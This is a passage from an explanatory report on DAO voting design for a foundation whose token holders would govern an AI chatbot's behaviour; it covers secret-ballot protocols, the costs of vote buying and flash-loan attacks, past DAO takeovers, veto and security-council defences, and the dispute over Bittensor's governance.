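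If seven of ten key shares are enough to decrypt the votes, seven colluding members can read them early and tell a large holder how many tokens would change the result. Any four members can block the count by refusing to take part. Members can't forge votes, because each voter signs their own vote. When voting ends, the platform publishes every choice beside the account that made it, so a vote buyer can check how the seller voted.

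### Counting without opening the ballots

Homomorphic encryption lets software add up votes while they stay encrypted. Write E(a) for the encrypted form of a number a. In the version that suits voting,

E(a) × E(b) = E(a + b)

Raising an encrypted vote to the power w multiplies the hidden number by w, which takes care of token weights. Suppose four voters hold 8, 4, 2 and 1 tokens, and yes counts as 1 and no as 0. If the holders of 8 and 1 vote yes, the software computes

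E(1)⁸ × E(0)⁴ × E(0)² × E(1)¹ = E(9)

A committee then decrypts only the total, 9. Each voter has to attach a zero-knowledge proof that their encrypted number is 0 or 1, since otherwise someone could encrypt 1,000. The committee also proves that it decrypted the total correctly, so it can't announce a false one.

Voters must still trust the committee members to decrypt only the total. If enough members collude, they can decrypt individual ballots, even years later if they have kept their key shares. They can also withhold the result. Voters can still sell their votes, because they can prove how they voted by revealing the random numbers their device used for encryption.

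Cicada, a protocol from Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, replaces the committee with a time-lock puzzle, which takes a known minimum time to solve however many computers work on it. After the deadline, anyone can solve the puzzle that contains the total. Nobody holds a key, but somebody has to do the calculation, and anyone can also open a single ballot by solving its puzzle.

### Hiding the voter instead of the vote

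Zero-knowledge proofs can also hide who cast a vote while leaving the vote itself readable. Semaphore, one of PSE's protocols, works much like World's identity check. A member publishes a choice with a proof that they hold the secret behind one of the registrations, without showing which one. The software rejects a second vote from the same registration.

The votes are not encrypted, so no committee can collude to decrypt them. The main risk is a dishonest membership administrator, who could register 500 fake members or remove real ones before they vote. The running total is visible throughout the vote, and members can prove how they voted by revealing their secret.

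Timing can also reveal how someone voted. If a member's phone connects at 14:03 and the only vote that minute is a yes, an observer can guess whose it was. Vocdoni's *Technical Deep-Dive* says that platforms that hide who cast each vote can safely publish results during voting if they have dealt with this problem.

The method suits a ballot better than a token vote. If an anonymous vote shows a weight of 5,137 tokens and only one registered wallet has that balance, the proof doesn't hide which wallet cast the vote.

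### Stopping voters from proving how they voted

MACI, short for Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, is designed to make receipts worthless. It works as follows.

1. A voter registers a public key and keeps the matching secret key.
2. The voter signs a choice, encrypts it so that only a coordinator can read it, and sends it to a smart contract.
3. At any time before the deadline, the voter can send another encrypted message that changes the choice or replaces the key.
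4. After the deadline, the coordinator decrypts the messages, ignores those signed with replaced keys, and counts each voter's latest valid choice.
5. The coordinator publishes the totals with a zero-knowledge proof that they follow from all the messages.

A seller can vote yes while the buyer watches. But the buyer can't tell whether the seller had already replaced the key, which would void that vote, or will change it an hour later.

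MACI's coordinator can read every vote, so a coordinator who works with a vote buyer can report which sellers cheated. The vote can also end without a result if the coordinator dislikes the outcome and withholds it, or loses the key. The proof only prevents a false count. MACI also doesn't support delegation, and outsiders can't see during the vote whether it has reached a quorum.

CRISP, a newer protocol, divides the coordinator's power among the members of a committee. Anyone can add an encrypted zero to anyone's stored ballot, which changes how the encrypted ballot looks but not the vote it contains. Voters therefore can't use a stored ballot to prove how they voted. This protection works only if enough people add zeros, and a large enough group of committee members could still decrypt the ballots.

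Letting people change their votes secretly is hard to combine with a public count. *FiltrumVote* (Kimura, Leskow and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a long-standing difficulty and offers a design meant to allow both in large electorates.

None of this helps if a buyer or a violent spouse watches the voter until the deadline. Ford argues that cryptography alone can't solve that problem, so his in-person events offer fake credentials. Votes cast with a fake credential appear to work but don't count. In a user study, 96 per cent of participants understood what the fake credentials were for and 76 per cent made at least one, but only 53 per cent said they would make one in real life.

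### Why token totals reveal votes

The four voters held 8, 4, 2 and 1 tokens, and the encrypted count published only the yes total, 9. That total reveals all four votes, because only 8 + 1 makes 9, so the holders of 8 and 1 tokens voted yes and the other two voted no. If each person had one vote instead, a yes total of 2 could come from any of six pairs of voters.

Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, tested how often this happens in real DAOs. They took 3,844 proposals from 31 DAOs on Snapshot, treated the votes as secret, and tried to recover them from the totals and the voters' token balances. They could then check their answers against the public record.

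The attack starts with the largest holders. Suppose the foundation publishes totals of 4.6 million tokens for yes and 1.4 million for no. A holder of 1.9 million must have voted yes, because that is more than the whole no total. Subtracting those tokens leaves 2.7 million for yes, and by the same reasoning a holder of 1.6 million also voted yes. That leaves 1.1 million for yes and 1.4 million for no, so a holder of 1.2 million must have voted no. Subtraction has now revealed the votes of three people who cast 78 per cent of the tokens.

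The second step searches for a combination of the remaining balances that matches the totals exactly. Token balances often have 18 decimal places, so a false match is very unlikely. Forty voters can split between yes and no in about a trillion ways, but the program divides them into two groups of 20, lists about a million sums for each, and looks for pairs that add up to the totals. This is practical on ordinary computers for up to 45 voters.

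The attack revealed at least one person's vote on 81 per cent of the proposals and everyone's vote on 29 per cent. On proposals where it revealed any votes, it exposed 42 per cent of voters on average, who held 85 per cent of the voting weight. It recovered every vote on 90 per cent of proposals with 45 voters or fewer, and failed only when people with identical balances had voted differently.

A large electorate is not enough to keep ballots secret. Arbitrum has about ten times as many voters per proposal as Aavegotchi, a DAO that runs a game, but its tokens are more concentrated. In very one-sided votes, subtraction alone exposed 88 per cent of the voting weight at Arbitrum and 38 per cent at Aavegotchi.

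### What rounding and noise can hide

Publishing less detail can protect small holders' votes, but not the vote of someone who holds a majority of the tokens. If the four voters' total is rounded to the nearest 5, the 9 becomes 10, which could stand for any true total from 8 to 12. Five combinations of voters fit, so the three smaller holders' votes are no longer exposed. But all five include the holder of 8 tokens, who has more than half of the 15, so even announcing only the winner reveals how that person voted.

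Breckenridge and colleagues instead add a random amount to the total. They draw it from a Laplace distribution, which makes small errors much more likely than large ones:

chance that the error is at most x = 1 − e^(−x ÷ b)

They choose b so that the error is no more than a tenth of all the tokens cast 95 per cent of the time. For the foundation's 6 million tokens, that limit is 600,000 and b is about 200,000, which is also the average size of the error. A true result of 3.1 million to 2.9 million could easily appear reversed. The platform therefore has to announce the correct winner separately, and when the published result is reversed, members would see a winner with fewer votes than the loser.

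Noise makes the exact search useless and weakens the subtraction. In the earlier example, an attacker who wanted to be 95 per cent sure would have to allow for 600,000 extra no votes. Only a holder with more than 2 million tokens could then be exposed, and the largest holder has 1.9 million.

The same study measures the benefit by the minimum cost of bribing enough voters to change the result, in simulations of 3,582 two-way votes. Compared with publishing every vote, noise multiplied that cost by only 1.5 on average, and publishing just the winner multiplied it by 2.9. In the 18 per cent of votes where at least five voters would have had to switch to change the result, the factors were 4.1 and 14.2. The simulations rely on guesses about how much voters cared and assume that nobody can prove their vote in some other way.

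Adding more noise than this gave little extra protection. It would also make the count harder to check, because outsiders can't match a deliberately wrong total to the ballots. Whoever draws the random amount can subtract it to recover the true total, so the foundation would need a committee to draw it jointly and prove it did so correctly. For a vote on political answers, giving each person one vote is a simpler defence. The total can then reveal everyone's vote only if the result is unanimous.

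### Which platforms use private voting in 2026

Snapshot has offered Shutter's temporary secrecy since 2022. PSE reports that by November 2025 more than 850 DAOs had used it for over 5,500 proposals and 350,000 votes. Shutter Network's *Introducing Shutter Governance* puts the number of votes at more than 370,000 and announces a version for councils, universities and unions.

Shutter and Snapshot also plan to keep votes permanently secret by counting them in encrypted form, according to Shutter Network's *Permanent Shielded Voting is Coming to Snapshot*. PSE rated this version as a proof of concept that was not ready for production. Much of the secrecy could be lost if someone used the token totals to work out individual votes. An ordinary computer can do this for up to about 45 votes. PSE's figures give an average of about 64 votes per proposal, and removing a few large holders would often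 bring that below 45.

Receipt-free voting is much rarer. Communities have used MACI to divide grants, including in some Gitcoin funding rounds. CRISP was still in testing when PSE reviewed it. Outside DAOs, opposition groups in Georgia, Russia and Iran have run unofficial votes with Freedom Tool, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to check passports. None of these votes was about how an AI model should behave.

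The foundation could use Shutter's temporary secrecy for grant votes now, since voters would hardly notice the change. Its vote on how the AI answers political questions needs lasting secrecy. MACI is the most mature of these protocols that also prevents vote buyers from confirming how someone voted, provided that the foundation gives each person one vote and appoints an outside coordinator with no stake in the result.

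## Estimate what it would cost to capture the vote

Secret ballots make it harder to buy votes one at a time, but anyone with enough money can still buy the tokens. The foundation can estimate what that would cost:

net cost = tokens needed × (average price paid − average resale price) + fees

An attacker who wants the treasury profits whenever this cost is less than the amount the winner can take. The foundation's treasury holds $20 million. Suppose holders cast the usual 6 million tokens, all against the attacker. The attacker can outvote them by buying just over 6 million tokens for about $6 million. The market value of all 100 million tokens, $100 million, therefore makes the foundation look much safer than it is. If the token falls to 20 cents after the theft, the attacker gets back $1.2 million by selling, which leaves a net cost of $4.8 million and a profit of $15.2 million.

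### Turnout and thin trading

That estimate assumes that the attacker can buy 6 million tokens without moving the price. Many tokens trade on automated exchanges, which set prices from a pool of two assets. If the pool holds T tokens and D dollars, then before fees

cost of buying q tokens = D × q ÷ (T − q)

With 10 million tokens and $10 million in the pool, the first token costs about $1, but buying 6 million costs $15 million, an average of $2.50 each.

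The attack may also provoke more people to vote. Holders have registered 20 million of the foundation's tokens to vote, so the attacker might need more than 20 million tokens to be sure of winning. The table applies the formula to the $20 million treasury, assuming tokens resell at 20 cents each.

| Opposing votes | Average price paid | Spent on tokens | Net cost | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
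| 6 million | $1.00 | $6 million | $4.8 million | $15.2 million profit |
| 6 million | $2.50 | $15 million | $13.8 million | $6.2 million profit |
| 20 million | $1.00 | $20 million | $16 million | $4 million profit |
| 20 million | $1.50 | $30 million | $26 million | $6 million loss |

Higher turnout or thin trading alone doesn't protect the treasury here, but the two together can.

Real token markets are often thin. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, compared the tokens available on the largest automated exchange with the votes that holders usually cast. In only two of the 26 DAOs they measured did that exchange have more tokens for sale than the average vote used. They call their figures a lower bound because they left out company-run exchanges, where market depth is harder to measure. An attacker can also buy slowly, which gives new sellers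 time to appear and keeps the price down.

*Blockchain Governance* (2024) calculated the price of enough tokens to reverse past votes at four large DAOs. Reversing most of those votes would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, assuming nobody else changed their vote. The study also found that the three or four largest holders could decide almost every vote by themselves without buying more tokens.

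Some of those holders may not appear in voting records. At six of the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, at least one account held more tokens than the total registered to vote. Its owner could have registered them and taken control at once.

Existing voters could also raid the treasury together. If holders of just over 10 million of the foundation's 20 million registered tokens voted to split the $20 million among themselves, each of their tokens would bring in almost $2, about twice its market price. Feichtinger and colleagues warn that such a raid could be rational once a treasury, not counting the DAO's own tokens, exceeds half the value of the registered votes. In March 2024 the treasury was worth 41 per cent of the registered votes at Gitcoin and 509 per cent at the currency project Ampleforth. They knew of no majority that had carried out such a raid. DigixDAO's token holders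 voted to empty its treasury, but they shared the money among all holders.

### Borrowing the votes

An attacker who borrows tokens pays interest instead of the purchase price. At 10 per cent a year, borrowing 6 million of the foundation's tokens for ten days would cost about $16,000. The lender would also want collateral, perhaps $9 million, but the attacker would get it back on returning the tokens. If the tokens fell in price during the loan, the lender would bear the loss.

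The main obstacle is finding that many tokens to borrow. Public loans can also expose an attacker. Feichtinger and colleagues report that in January 2022 Justin Sun, the founder of the blockchain TRON, allegedly borrowed a large number of tokens from the lending project MakerDAO to influence a poll there. The tokens were returned after other members noticed, and were never used to vote.

A flash loan requires no collateral because the borrower takes, uses and returns the tokens within one blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including whatever the borrower did with the tokens. The lender therefore risks very little and will lend enormous sums to a stranger. Flash loans are only dangerous to a DAO that lets someone acquire votes and use them within the same transaction.

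### Paying people for their votes

Bribery can be cheaper than either method because the holders keep their tokens. By Buterin's arithmetic, a briber could swing the foundation's typical vote for about $1,200, paying some 600 average holders $2 each. Such a small bribe is enough because each holder has so little chance of deciding the result.

The estimate is much higher under a more cautious model in *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023), which assumes that a briber must pay each voter slightly more than that voter would lose if the result changed. The same 600 holders, who stand to lose $1,000 each, would then want about $600,000 in total. The total is higher because this model assumes that holders consider the harm the proposal would do, rather than their own small chance of affecting the result. Both sums are small compared with a $20 million treasury.

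Organising hundreds of bribes is the harder part. In a DAO with four dominant holders, a briber can make a few private offers. When votes are spread widely, the briber needs a system that reaches many strangers, checks that they vote as agreed and pays them reliably. Austgen and colleagues therefore argue that the risk of large-scale bribery rises as a DAO becomes less concentrated.

Austgen and colleagues built a working prototype of a vote-buying system, called a Dark DAO, to show that the threat is realistic. It uses sealed hardware to pay people only if they vote as directed, while hiding who has taken part. Other members can't detect the bribery, so they have no reason to organise against it. A second version is easier to use but hides less. Austgen and colleagues thought voting power in existing DAOs was too concentrated for Dark DAOs to be a current threat, and Feichtinger and colleagues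 knew of no active one in 2024.

Open vote markets exist. Holders can deposit tokens with Paladin Lending, which rents out the votes and shares the fees among them. The customer never receives the tokens and so needs no collateral. Feichtinger and colleagues found that Paladin's pools were too small to capture a DAO unless combined with another method. At Curve, projects compete openly to pay holders to direct the exchange's rewards to the projects' own trading pools. Fábrega and colleagues also report active marketplaces for votes.

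The largest bribe in the survey was offered publicly. In September 2021, a proposal at the lending protocol Venus would have given a new group voting and financial control, and its author promised supporters $29 million in tokens. The proposal initially passed, but Venus's developers cancelled it.

Delegates are an obvious target for bribery because they control other people's votes and lose little if the token's price falls. But most are publicly known and could lose their reputation or face criminal charges. Only four of the survey's 28 incidents involved bribery, while 14 involved buying, borrowing or suddenly using a large block of tokens.

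### Four takeovers

**Build Finance, February 2022.** This DAO funded new cryptocurrency projects, and its treasury had held $522,000 the previous August. An attacker gathered its BUILD tokens, buying at least some of them on exchanges, and proposed taking over the power to create more. On 9 February a moderator warned members, who voted the proposal down. According to The Block's *Build Finance DAO suffers 'hostile governance takeover,' loses $470,000* (2022), the attacker then moved the tokens to another wallet and tried again. The software that announced new proposals did not announce the second one, and it passed on 10 February.

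The DAO relied on people noticing a threat, and that safeguard failed within a day. *Who Controls a DAO?* (2022) reports a turnout of only about 5,000 of 130,000 tokens. The attacker created more than a billion new tokens, sold some with treasury assets, and took about $470,000. The team contacted the attacker but recovered nothing.

Beanstalk ran a currency meant to hold its value at one dollar. Its rules let a two-thirds majority carry out an emergency proposal after 24 hours, as the security firm Halborn explains. An attacker submitted a proposal, waited 24 hours and took a flash loan of about $1 billion on 17 April 2022. The attacker used it to buy more than two thirds of the votes, then approved and executed the proposal immediately.

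The 24-hour wait failed as a safeguard because it didn't apply to the votes. Members had a day to read the proposal but no warning of who would control the result. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the total loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) reports the theft of about $77 million in users' assets. The development team shut off voting, paused the system and planned a relaunch with new capital.

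An audit of Beanstalk's code hadn't prevented the hijack. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the auditor said the live code differed from the code it had checked, but the developers disputed this.

Steem is a blockchain for social media, and its token holders elect the 20 main "witnesses" who run it. In February 2020, Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company behind Steem's main website, and with it about 30 per cent of the tokens. The witnesses froze those tokens. In March, Sun's side replaced all 20 witnesses with help from the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, which voted with tokens they held but didn't necessarily own.

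The election rules made this easier. Each holder could vote for up to 30 witnesses, giving each one the full weight of their tokens, so the largest bloc could fill every seat. If each token had counted for only one witness, a bloc with 60 per cent of the vote would have won about 12 of the 20 seats. A year earlier, *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) had warned that a few large holders heavily influenced these elections and that one holder might gain control of the whole group of witnesses.

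*Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (The Block, 2020) reports that Binance and Huobi denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes. Sun defended TRON's decision as a defeat of "hackers" who had frozen Steemit's lawful property. He kept control of Steem, but on 20 March his opponents launched a copy called Hive. Bits of Blocks reports that Hive gave Steem's holders one new token for each old one, except for Steemit's stake.

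In July 2024, a group known as the Golden Boys won a vote to put 499,000 of the lending protocol Compound's COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group had created. Members had voted down two earlier versions. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) traces the third attempt. Over four months, 29 wallets had received about 564,000 COMP through exchanges, and they borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. About 83 per cent of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, less than half the number of tokens borrowed.

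At July's price of about $48, the tokens from the exchanges were worth roughly $27 million, more than the sum at stake. But their owners could resell them, and a 10 per cent fall in price would have cost them less than $3 million. The formula should therefore include the resale price.

Opponents had underestimated the group's holdings at around 325,000 tokens. Nobody could veto the result. The group defended its plan as a way to earn a return on idle tokens, while critics called it an attack. In a settlement, the group gave up the proposal in return for a plan to share some of Compound's revenue with people who stake COMP. Members later appointed someone with a veto.

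### What the defences cost

Counting balances before voting starts defeats flash loans, but choosing when to count them is difficult. An early version of the voting system Snapshot X counted balances just before someone submitted a proposal. Only the proposer knew when that would be and so could borrow tokens for that instant. The corrected version counts balances just before voting opens, which gives everyone notice but also gives an attacker time to buy tokens. The foundation could instead use each account's average balance over the previous 90 days. Someone who bought 6 million tokens the day before the count would get about 67,000 votes from them. However, honest newcomers would also have to wait three months for their full voting power.

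Rules about the final hours of a vote could have changed the result at Compound. Some DAOs extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches quorum late. The staking project Lido allows only votes against a proposal in the final phase, so supporters can't win with a last-minute surge. But opponents can wait until that phase to vote, when supporters can no longer respond. Pahari and colleagues found that only four of the 48 DAOs they studied had either protection.

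Execution delays give people time to react after a vote. Of the 24 DAOs in that study that vote on-chain, nine had no delay and the rest waited between one and three days. A delay lets people withdraw their money, but it protects the treasury only if somebody has the power to stop the payment. Delays also hold up urgent repairs, so designers add emergency routes like the one at Beanstalk.

A quorum protects projects with low turnout from small attackers. At Build Finance, a requirement of 10,000 votes in favour would have blocked a proposal on which holders voted with about 5,000 tokens. But a quorum does little against a large buyer, whose own votes count towards it. If the foundation required 10 million votes in favour, an attacker would need at least $10 million, but no ordinary proposal would pass at the usual turnout of 6 million votes.

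Vetoes have the best record. Pahari and colleagues identified ten past attacks in which someone acquired tokens to win a vote. Five failed, all because a trusted person or group could cancel the proposal or refuse to carry it out. But a veto works only if its holder monitors proposals. In 2021, an attacker with 4 per cent of Yuan Finance's tokens won a vote that the project's vetoer didn't cancel, and took about $280,000. A veto can also block a decision that most members want, so the foundation has to choose its holder carefully.

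Members without a veto may have to threaten to destroy the assets they are defending. In November 2023, an attacker tried to seize the assets of Indexed Finance, a largely abandoned investment project, and narrowly lost. Six days later, a second attacker bought more tokens and was set to win. But members had already begun voting on a proposal to lock the assets away permanently. It was due to take effect before the attacker's proposal, and the attacker settled for about $10,000.

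The right to leave with a share of the treasury removes most of what an attacker could gain. If everyone else left before the foundation's attacker took control, the attacker would be entitled to only $1.2 million for 6 million tokens. Nouns, a DAO that sells digital art, has let dissenting members split off in this way. But people may also buy tokens just to cash them in. In 2022, Yam Finance's token traded at 11 cents but would have been worth 25 cents under a redemption plan that holders had approved. Members must also notice the danger in time, and the right works only for divisible assets.

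A spending limit is simpler. If the contract pays out no more than $1 million a month, an attacker has to keep winning votes for 20 months to empty the treasury. The foundation could no longer make large payments quickly, but this would matter little because it mostly makes grants of about $50,000.

### When the prize is how a model behaves

Allen and colleagues expect vote buying and control by small minorities to carry over to any DAO that governs AI. They don't estimate what a model's behaviour would be worth to an attacker, and none of the cases above involved an AI model, so what follows is inference.

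An attacker could rationally spend more than the treasury holds, because winning the vote also gives control of the foundation's chatbot. A company might pay to have the chatbot recommend its products, and a state or political group might pay, without expecting any profit, to change how the chatbot describes an election. A campaign willing to spend $2 to reach each of the chatbot's 5 million users would have a budget of $10 million, more than the $6 million needed to capture a typical vote. Steem is a partial precedent, since the fight there was over control of a network rather than cash in a treasury.

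The attack may also cost much less than a theft, because emptying the treasury destroys the token's value, while slightly biased answers may not affect it at all. An attacker who buys 6 million tokens at $1 and later sells them at 95 cents loses $300,000, or 6 cents per user. By this reasoning, a political vote could be the cheapest to capture even though it has the most serious consequences.

Members would notice an empty treasury within minutes because anyone can read the balance, but bias in the system's answers is much harder to establish. If a change raised the share of misleading answers about elections from 2 to 4 per cent, a tester would need about 1,100 answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Members might still disagree about which answers were misleading.

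The attacker might also win the vote by hiding what a proposal does. In May 2023 members of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, approved a proposal that looked almost the same as an earlier one but contained a function that let its author replace the code after the vote. A set of training examples could also contain a few that don't match the proposal's description. The foundation should publish the exact files before voting starts and check that the engineer uses only those files.

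Several of the defences lose their value here. A spending limit has no effect on a change to the model's answers, and users can't take a share of the chatbot with them when they leave. An execution delay becomes more useful if the foundation uses it to run the old and new versions on the same election questions and publish the differences. Members can also reverse a bad change later, unless the attacker has used the vote to publish the model's weights, but a reversal the week after an election comes too late to protect that election.

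Moving this decision from tokens to a ballot would prevent attackers from buying votes on the token market, but it wouldn't necessarily make the decision more expensive to capture. If an attacker were losing by 10,000 votes, renting 10,001 identities at $50 each would cost about $500,000, and paying 5,001 real voters $50 each to switch sides would cost about half that. If a million users voted and the attacker were behind by 100,000, the rented identities would cost about $5 million, nearly as much as the tokens. The foundation should estimate the cost for close results as well as typical ones, and use ballots that don't let people prove how they voted.

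## Find out who can override the vote

Someone who can override a vote doesn't need to buy votes. If three of the foundation's employees hold keys that can rewrite its contract, they can defeat a unanimous vote of all 100 million tokens. A designer should trace an approved proposal from the vote count until it takes effect, noting everyone who could refuse to carry it out, and then look for anyone who could take the same action without a vote.

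### Six powers to check

| Power | Question to ask | How the foundation's staff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the code | Which account can replace the voting contract? | Install rules that ignore the votes |
| Sign for the treasury | Who holds the keys, and how many must sign? | Leave an approved $50,000 grant unpaid |
| Stop payments | Who can pause or cancel a transaction? | Freeze a grant to a critic |
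| Run the servers | Who operates the chatbot and the voting website? | Keep the old political answers |
| Own the name | Who controls the domain, trademark and app store account? | Keep the users when members leave to start a copy |
| Set the agenda | Who can submit a proposal, and who words it? | Never hold a vote on replacing the staff |

The code comes first because whoever controls it can often take the next two powers too. A smart contract's code normally can't change after launch, so developers often put a second contract in front of it. Users send instructions to the front contract, which forwards them to whichever version of the code its administrator has selected. If employees control the administrator's account, they can replace "pay when a majority votes yes" with "pay this address". Outsiders can look up that account on the ledger. Making the voting contract its own administrator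 removes the insiders' power, but anyone who captures a vote can then rewrite all the rules.

Control of the name is easy to overlook. Steem's dissenters could copy the ledger, but they had to call the copy Hive and persuade people to switch. The foundation's members would find this harder, because 5 million people already have the app and receive updates from whoever controls its app store account.

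Control of the agenda doesn't show up in the voting record, because nobody can count the proposals that never reached a ballot. If a proposal needs the backing of 1 million tokens, it takes 200 average holders to bring it to a vote.

### Multisignature wallets and security councils

A multisignature wallet requires signatures from k of its n keys. Anyone who controls k keys can spend the money, and n − k + 1 key holders can block a payment by refusing to sign. In an example from Taostats' *Bittensor · Multisig Guide*, a wallet with three keys needed all three to transfer 0.01 TAO. The first signer wrote the whole transaction to the ledger, so the others could read what they were approving.

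If thieves have an independent 5 per cent chance of stealing each key, they get control of a two-of-three wallet about one time in 140, and of a five-of-seven wallet less than one time in 150,000. But if all seven signers work for one company, they probably also share a legal jurisdiction, and a single order could reach all of them. The foundation should therefore publish who the signers are and who pays them. Lido does some of this for its committees by listing signers' addresses with links to signed messages. For one committee, it also gives the wallet's purpose, its five-of-seven requirement and the forum discussion that set it up.

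A security council is a group that uses such a wallet to act when a vote would be too slow or has gone wrong. Past attacks on DAOs support having one, since vetoes or refusals to carry out a vote's result stopped all five failed takeovers that Pahari and colleagues identified. Councils can also repair code without announcing the flaw a week in advance. The DAO lost its money in 2016 while fixes were waiting for members' approval.

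The objection is that the council can use the same keys to cancel a decision that most members want. How serious this is depends on what happens when the council does nothing. Under a veto, an approved proposal goes ahead unless the council stops it, whereas ratification requires the council's agreement before anything happens. NEAR Protocol's holders approved a 24-month plan to cut the maximum yearly issue of new tokens from 2.5 to 1.6 per cent. According to Brooks (2026), in *NEAR Governance Approves 24-Month Path to 1.6% Issuance*, the plan still needed ratification by NEAR's Security Council and adoption by its validators. A council with that role is closer to a second legislative chamber than to a safeguard for emergencies.

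Founders often keep special powers at the start and promise to give them up. Taiko, another blockchain project, launched its DAO with Security Council members running it as a test, and planned to transfer the contracts over the following weeks. Polkadot started in 2020 with a "sudo" key, which could issue any command to the network, and removed it about two months later, once a council, a technical committee and public referendums were in place.

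The foundation could give its council seven days to cancel a proposal but no power to spend money or write new rules. It should make the council publish its reasons, and let members replace councillors in a vote that the council can't cancel. Emergency repairs need a stronger power, so more councillors should have to agree before using it. Under Arbitrum's original rules, token holders elected a council of twelve, and nine of them had to sign an emergency change to the code.

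### Who can change Bittensor

Bittensor's rules once let large validators block its developers' proposals. According to its December 2024 documentation, a "Triumvirate" of employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which built the network, wrote the proposals, and a Senate of large validators voted on them. A proposal took effect once more than half the Senate had approved it and a Triumvirate member had closed it.

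According to Bittensor's *Senate*, a senator needed more than 2 per cent of all stake, including stake delegated by others. The Senate could therefore never have more than 49 members. Ordinary holders were represented only through the validator they had chosen, and Lui and Sun found that a few wallets held most of the stake. Senators voted on the Triumvirate's proposals, not their own.

By mid-2026 Bittensor's developers had removed the Senate's voting function from the code, ending even that check. The project's governance page stated that "there is no on-chain voting today". Three Opentensor Foundation keys control sudo, and through it every change to the network's code.

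An upgrade needs two approvals, one from the automated system that builds the software and one from the Triumvirate. RaoFoundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)* reported in August 2026 that the automated system had approved the upgrade, which would take effect once the Triumvirate did too. Anyone can rebuild the software from the published code and compare it byte for byte with the version awaiting signatures. This check can reveal a hidden change, but it doesn't let outsiders block an upgrade. RaoFoundation, the organisation that hosts the code on GitHub, lists no public members there, so its page doesn't show who controls the automated approval.

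The Foundation also runs the computers that add entries to the ledger. Bittensor defends this centralised model as useful for getting the network started, but accepts that it has to end.

A replacement for sudo exists on paper. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out the steps.

1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits a change.
2. The three members of the Triumvirate have seven days to vote. Two votes in favour send the change forward. If it doesn't get them in time, it fails.
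3. Up to 32 reviewers then have between one and two days to respond. Half the seats go to the largest validators and half to the owners of the highest-priced subnets that are at least 180 days old.
4. If 75 per cent of the reviewers approve, the change takes effect at once. If 51 per cent object, it fails. Otherwise it takes effect when the time runs out.

With 32 reviewers, blocking a change takes 17 objections, so neither the validators nor the subnet owners could block one alone. If most reviewers stayed silent, a proposal would pass, whereas under the old rules it failed if most senators did. Any plan to abolish the Triumvirate would also need two of its three members' votes. Whoever holds sudo at the start would choose the first proposers, while on Polkadot, any token holder who puts up a deposit can propose a referendum.

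The plan would still be an improvement, because it would let 32 people outside the Triumvirate stop a change, which nobody outside it can do today. But ordinary TAO holders wouldn't get a direct vote, and Bittensor concedes that the plan adds no check on the Triumvirate until the reviewers' seats are filled.

### Covenant's departure

Covenant AI ran three of Bittensor's fifteen largest subnets by market value. On Templar, the biggest of the three, more than 70 independent contributors trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre exits network as TAO falls 15* called this the largest decentralised training run of its kind.

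On 9 April 2026 Covenant announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, who had once worked at the Opentensor Foundation, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre". The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant blamed "punitive actions" by Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves. Steeves replied on X the next day. The table compares the claims and replies in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) with what both sides accept or other evidence shows.

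| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply | Established |
|---|---|---|
| He suspended payments to Covenant's subnets | He can't suspend payments, but he sold some of his tokens in those subnets | Sales of a subnet's tokens could lower its payments |
| He removed Covenant's control over its chat channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting criticism, then restored the ability | The temporary restriction |
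| He shut down Covenant's infrastructure | "Not even sure what this one means" | Nothing |
| He sold tokens to put pressure on Covenant | The sales came to under 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams | He sold tokens, but his motive is in dispute |
| He effectively controls the three keys | No reply | The Foundation holds the keys |

The dispute over payments is partly about the formula that set each subnet's share of new TAO. Gaspar explains that the share depended at the time on a moving average of the money flowing into and out of the subnet. Anyone could therefore reduce a subnet's income by selling its tokens, even without special privileges. But the average moved slowly, over about 87 days, so a small sale should have made little difference unless the subnet was already close to receiving nothing. The ledger records the payments, so an independent analyst could compare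 them with the formula.

Dare's wider charge is partly right, because the three keys gave the Foundation control over the code, despite what the network's admirers said about decentralisation. That doesn't prove that Steeves told the signers what to do, or that anyone used the keys against Covenant.

Covenant itself hurt other investors by selling all its subnet tokens, after which the prices of those subnets fell by as much as 40 per cent almost at once. Steeves alleged that Dare wanted to raise money on the strength of Templar's success. Gaspar largely sided with Steeves, writing that he had "dispelled" many of the allegations and that Covenant's statement was entirely AI-written. This defence is weak because a statement drafted by AI can still be true, and Steeves's denials are one party's word and left out the question of control.

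TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, recovered to $294, and later dropped to about $262. The Block reported an initial fall of 15 per cent, while Gaspar reported a fall of 24 per cent within hours. Investors had several reasons to sell, including the loss of three leading subnets, so we can't tell from the price which side they believed.

### What Bittensor has changed since April

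The first reform addressed Steeves's complaint about Covenant but not Covenant's complaint about him. TAO Daily's *Bittensor community presses Const on the conviction upgrade* reports that Steeves proposed conviction, a contest for subnet ownership decided by locked tokens, on a community call to deal with owners who abandon their subnets and keep collecting from them.

*The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) reports that conviction became able to transfer ownership in July. Originally, all candidates' combined conviction had to pass 10 per cent. Two upgrades in August changed this test. The second, according to Bittensor's *Releases*, requires a single candidate to reach 18 per cent.

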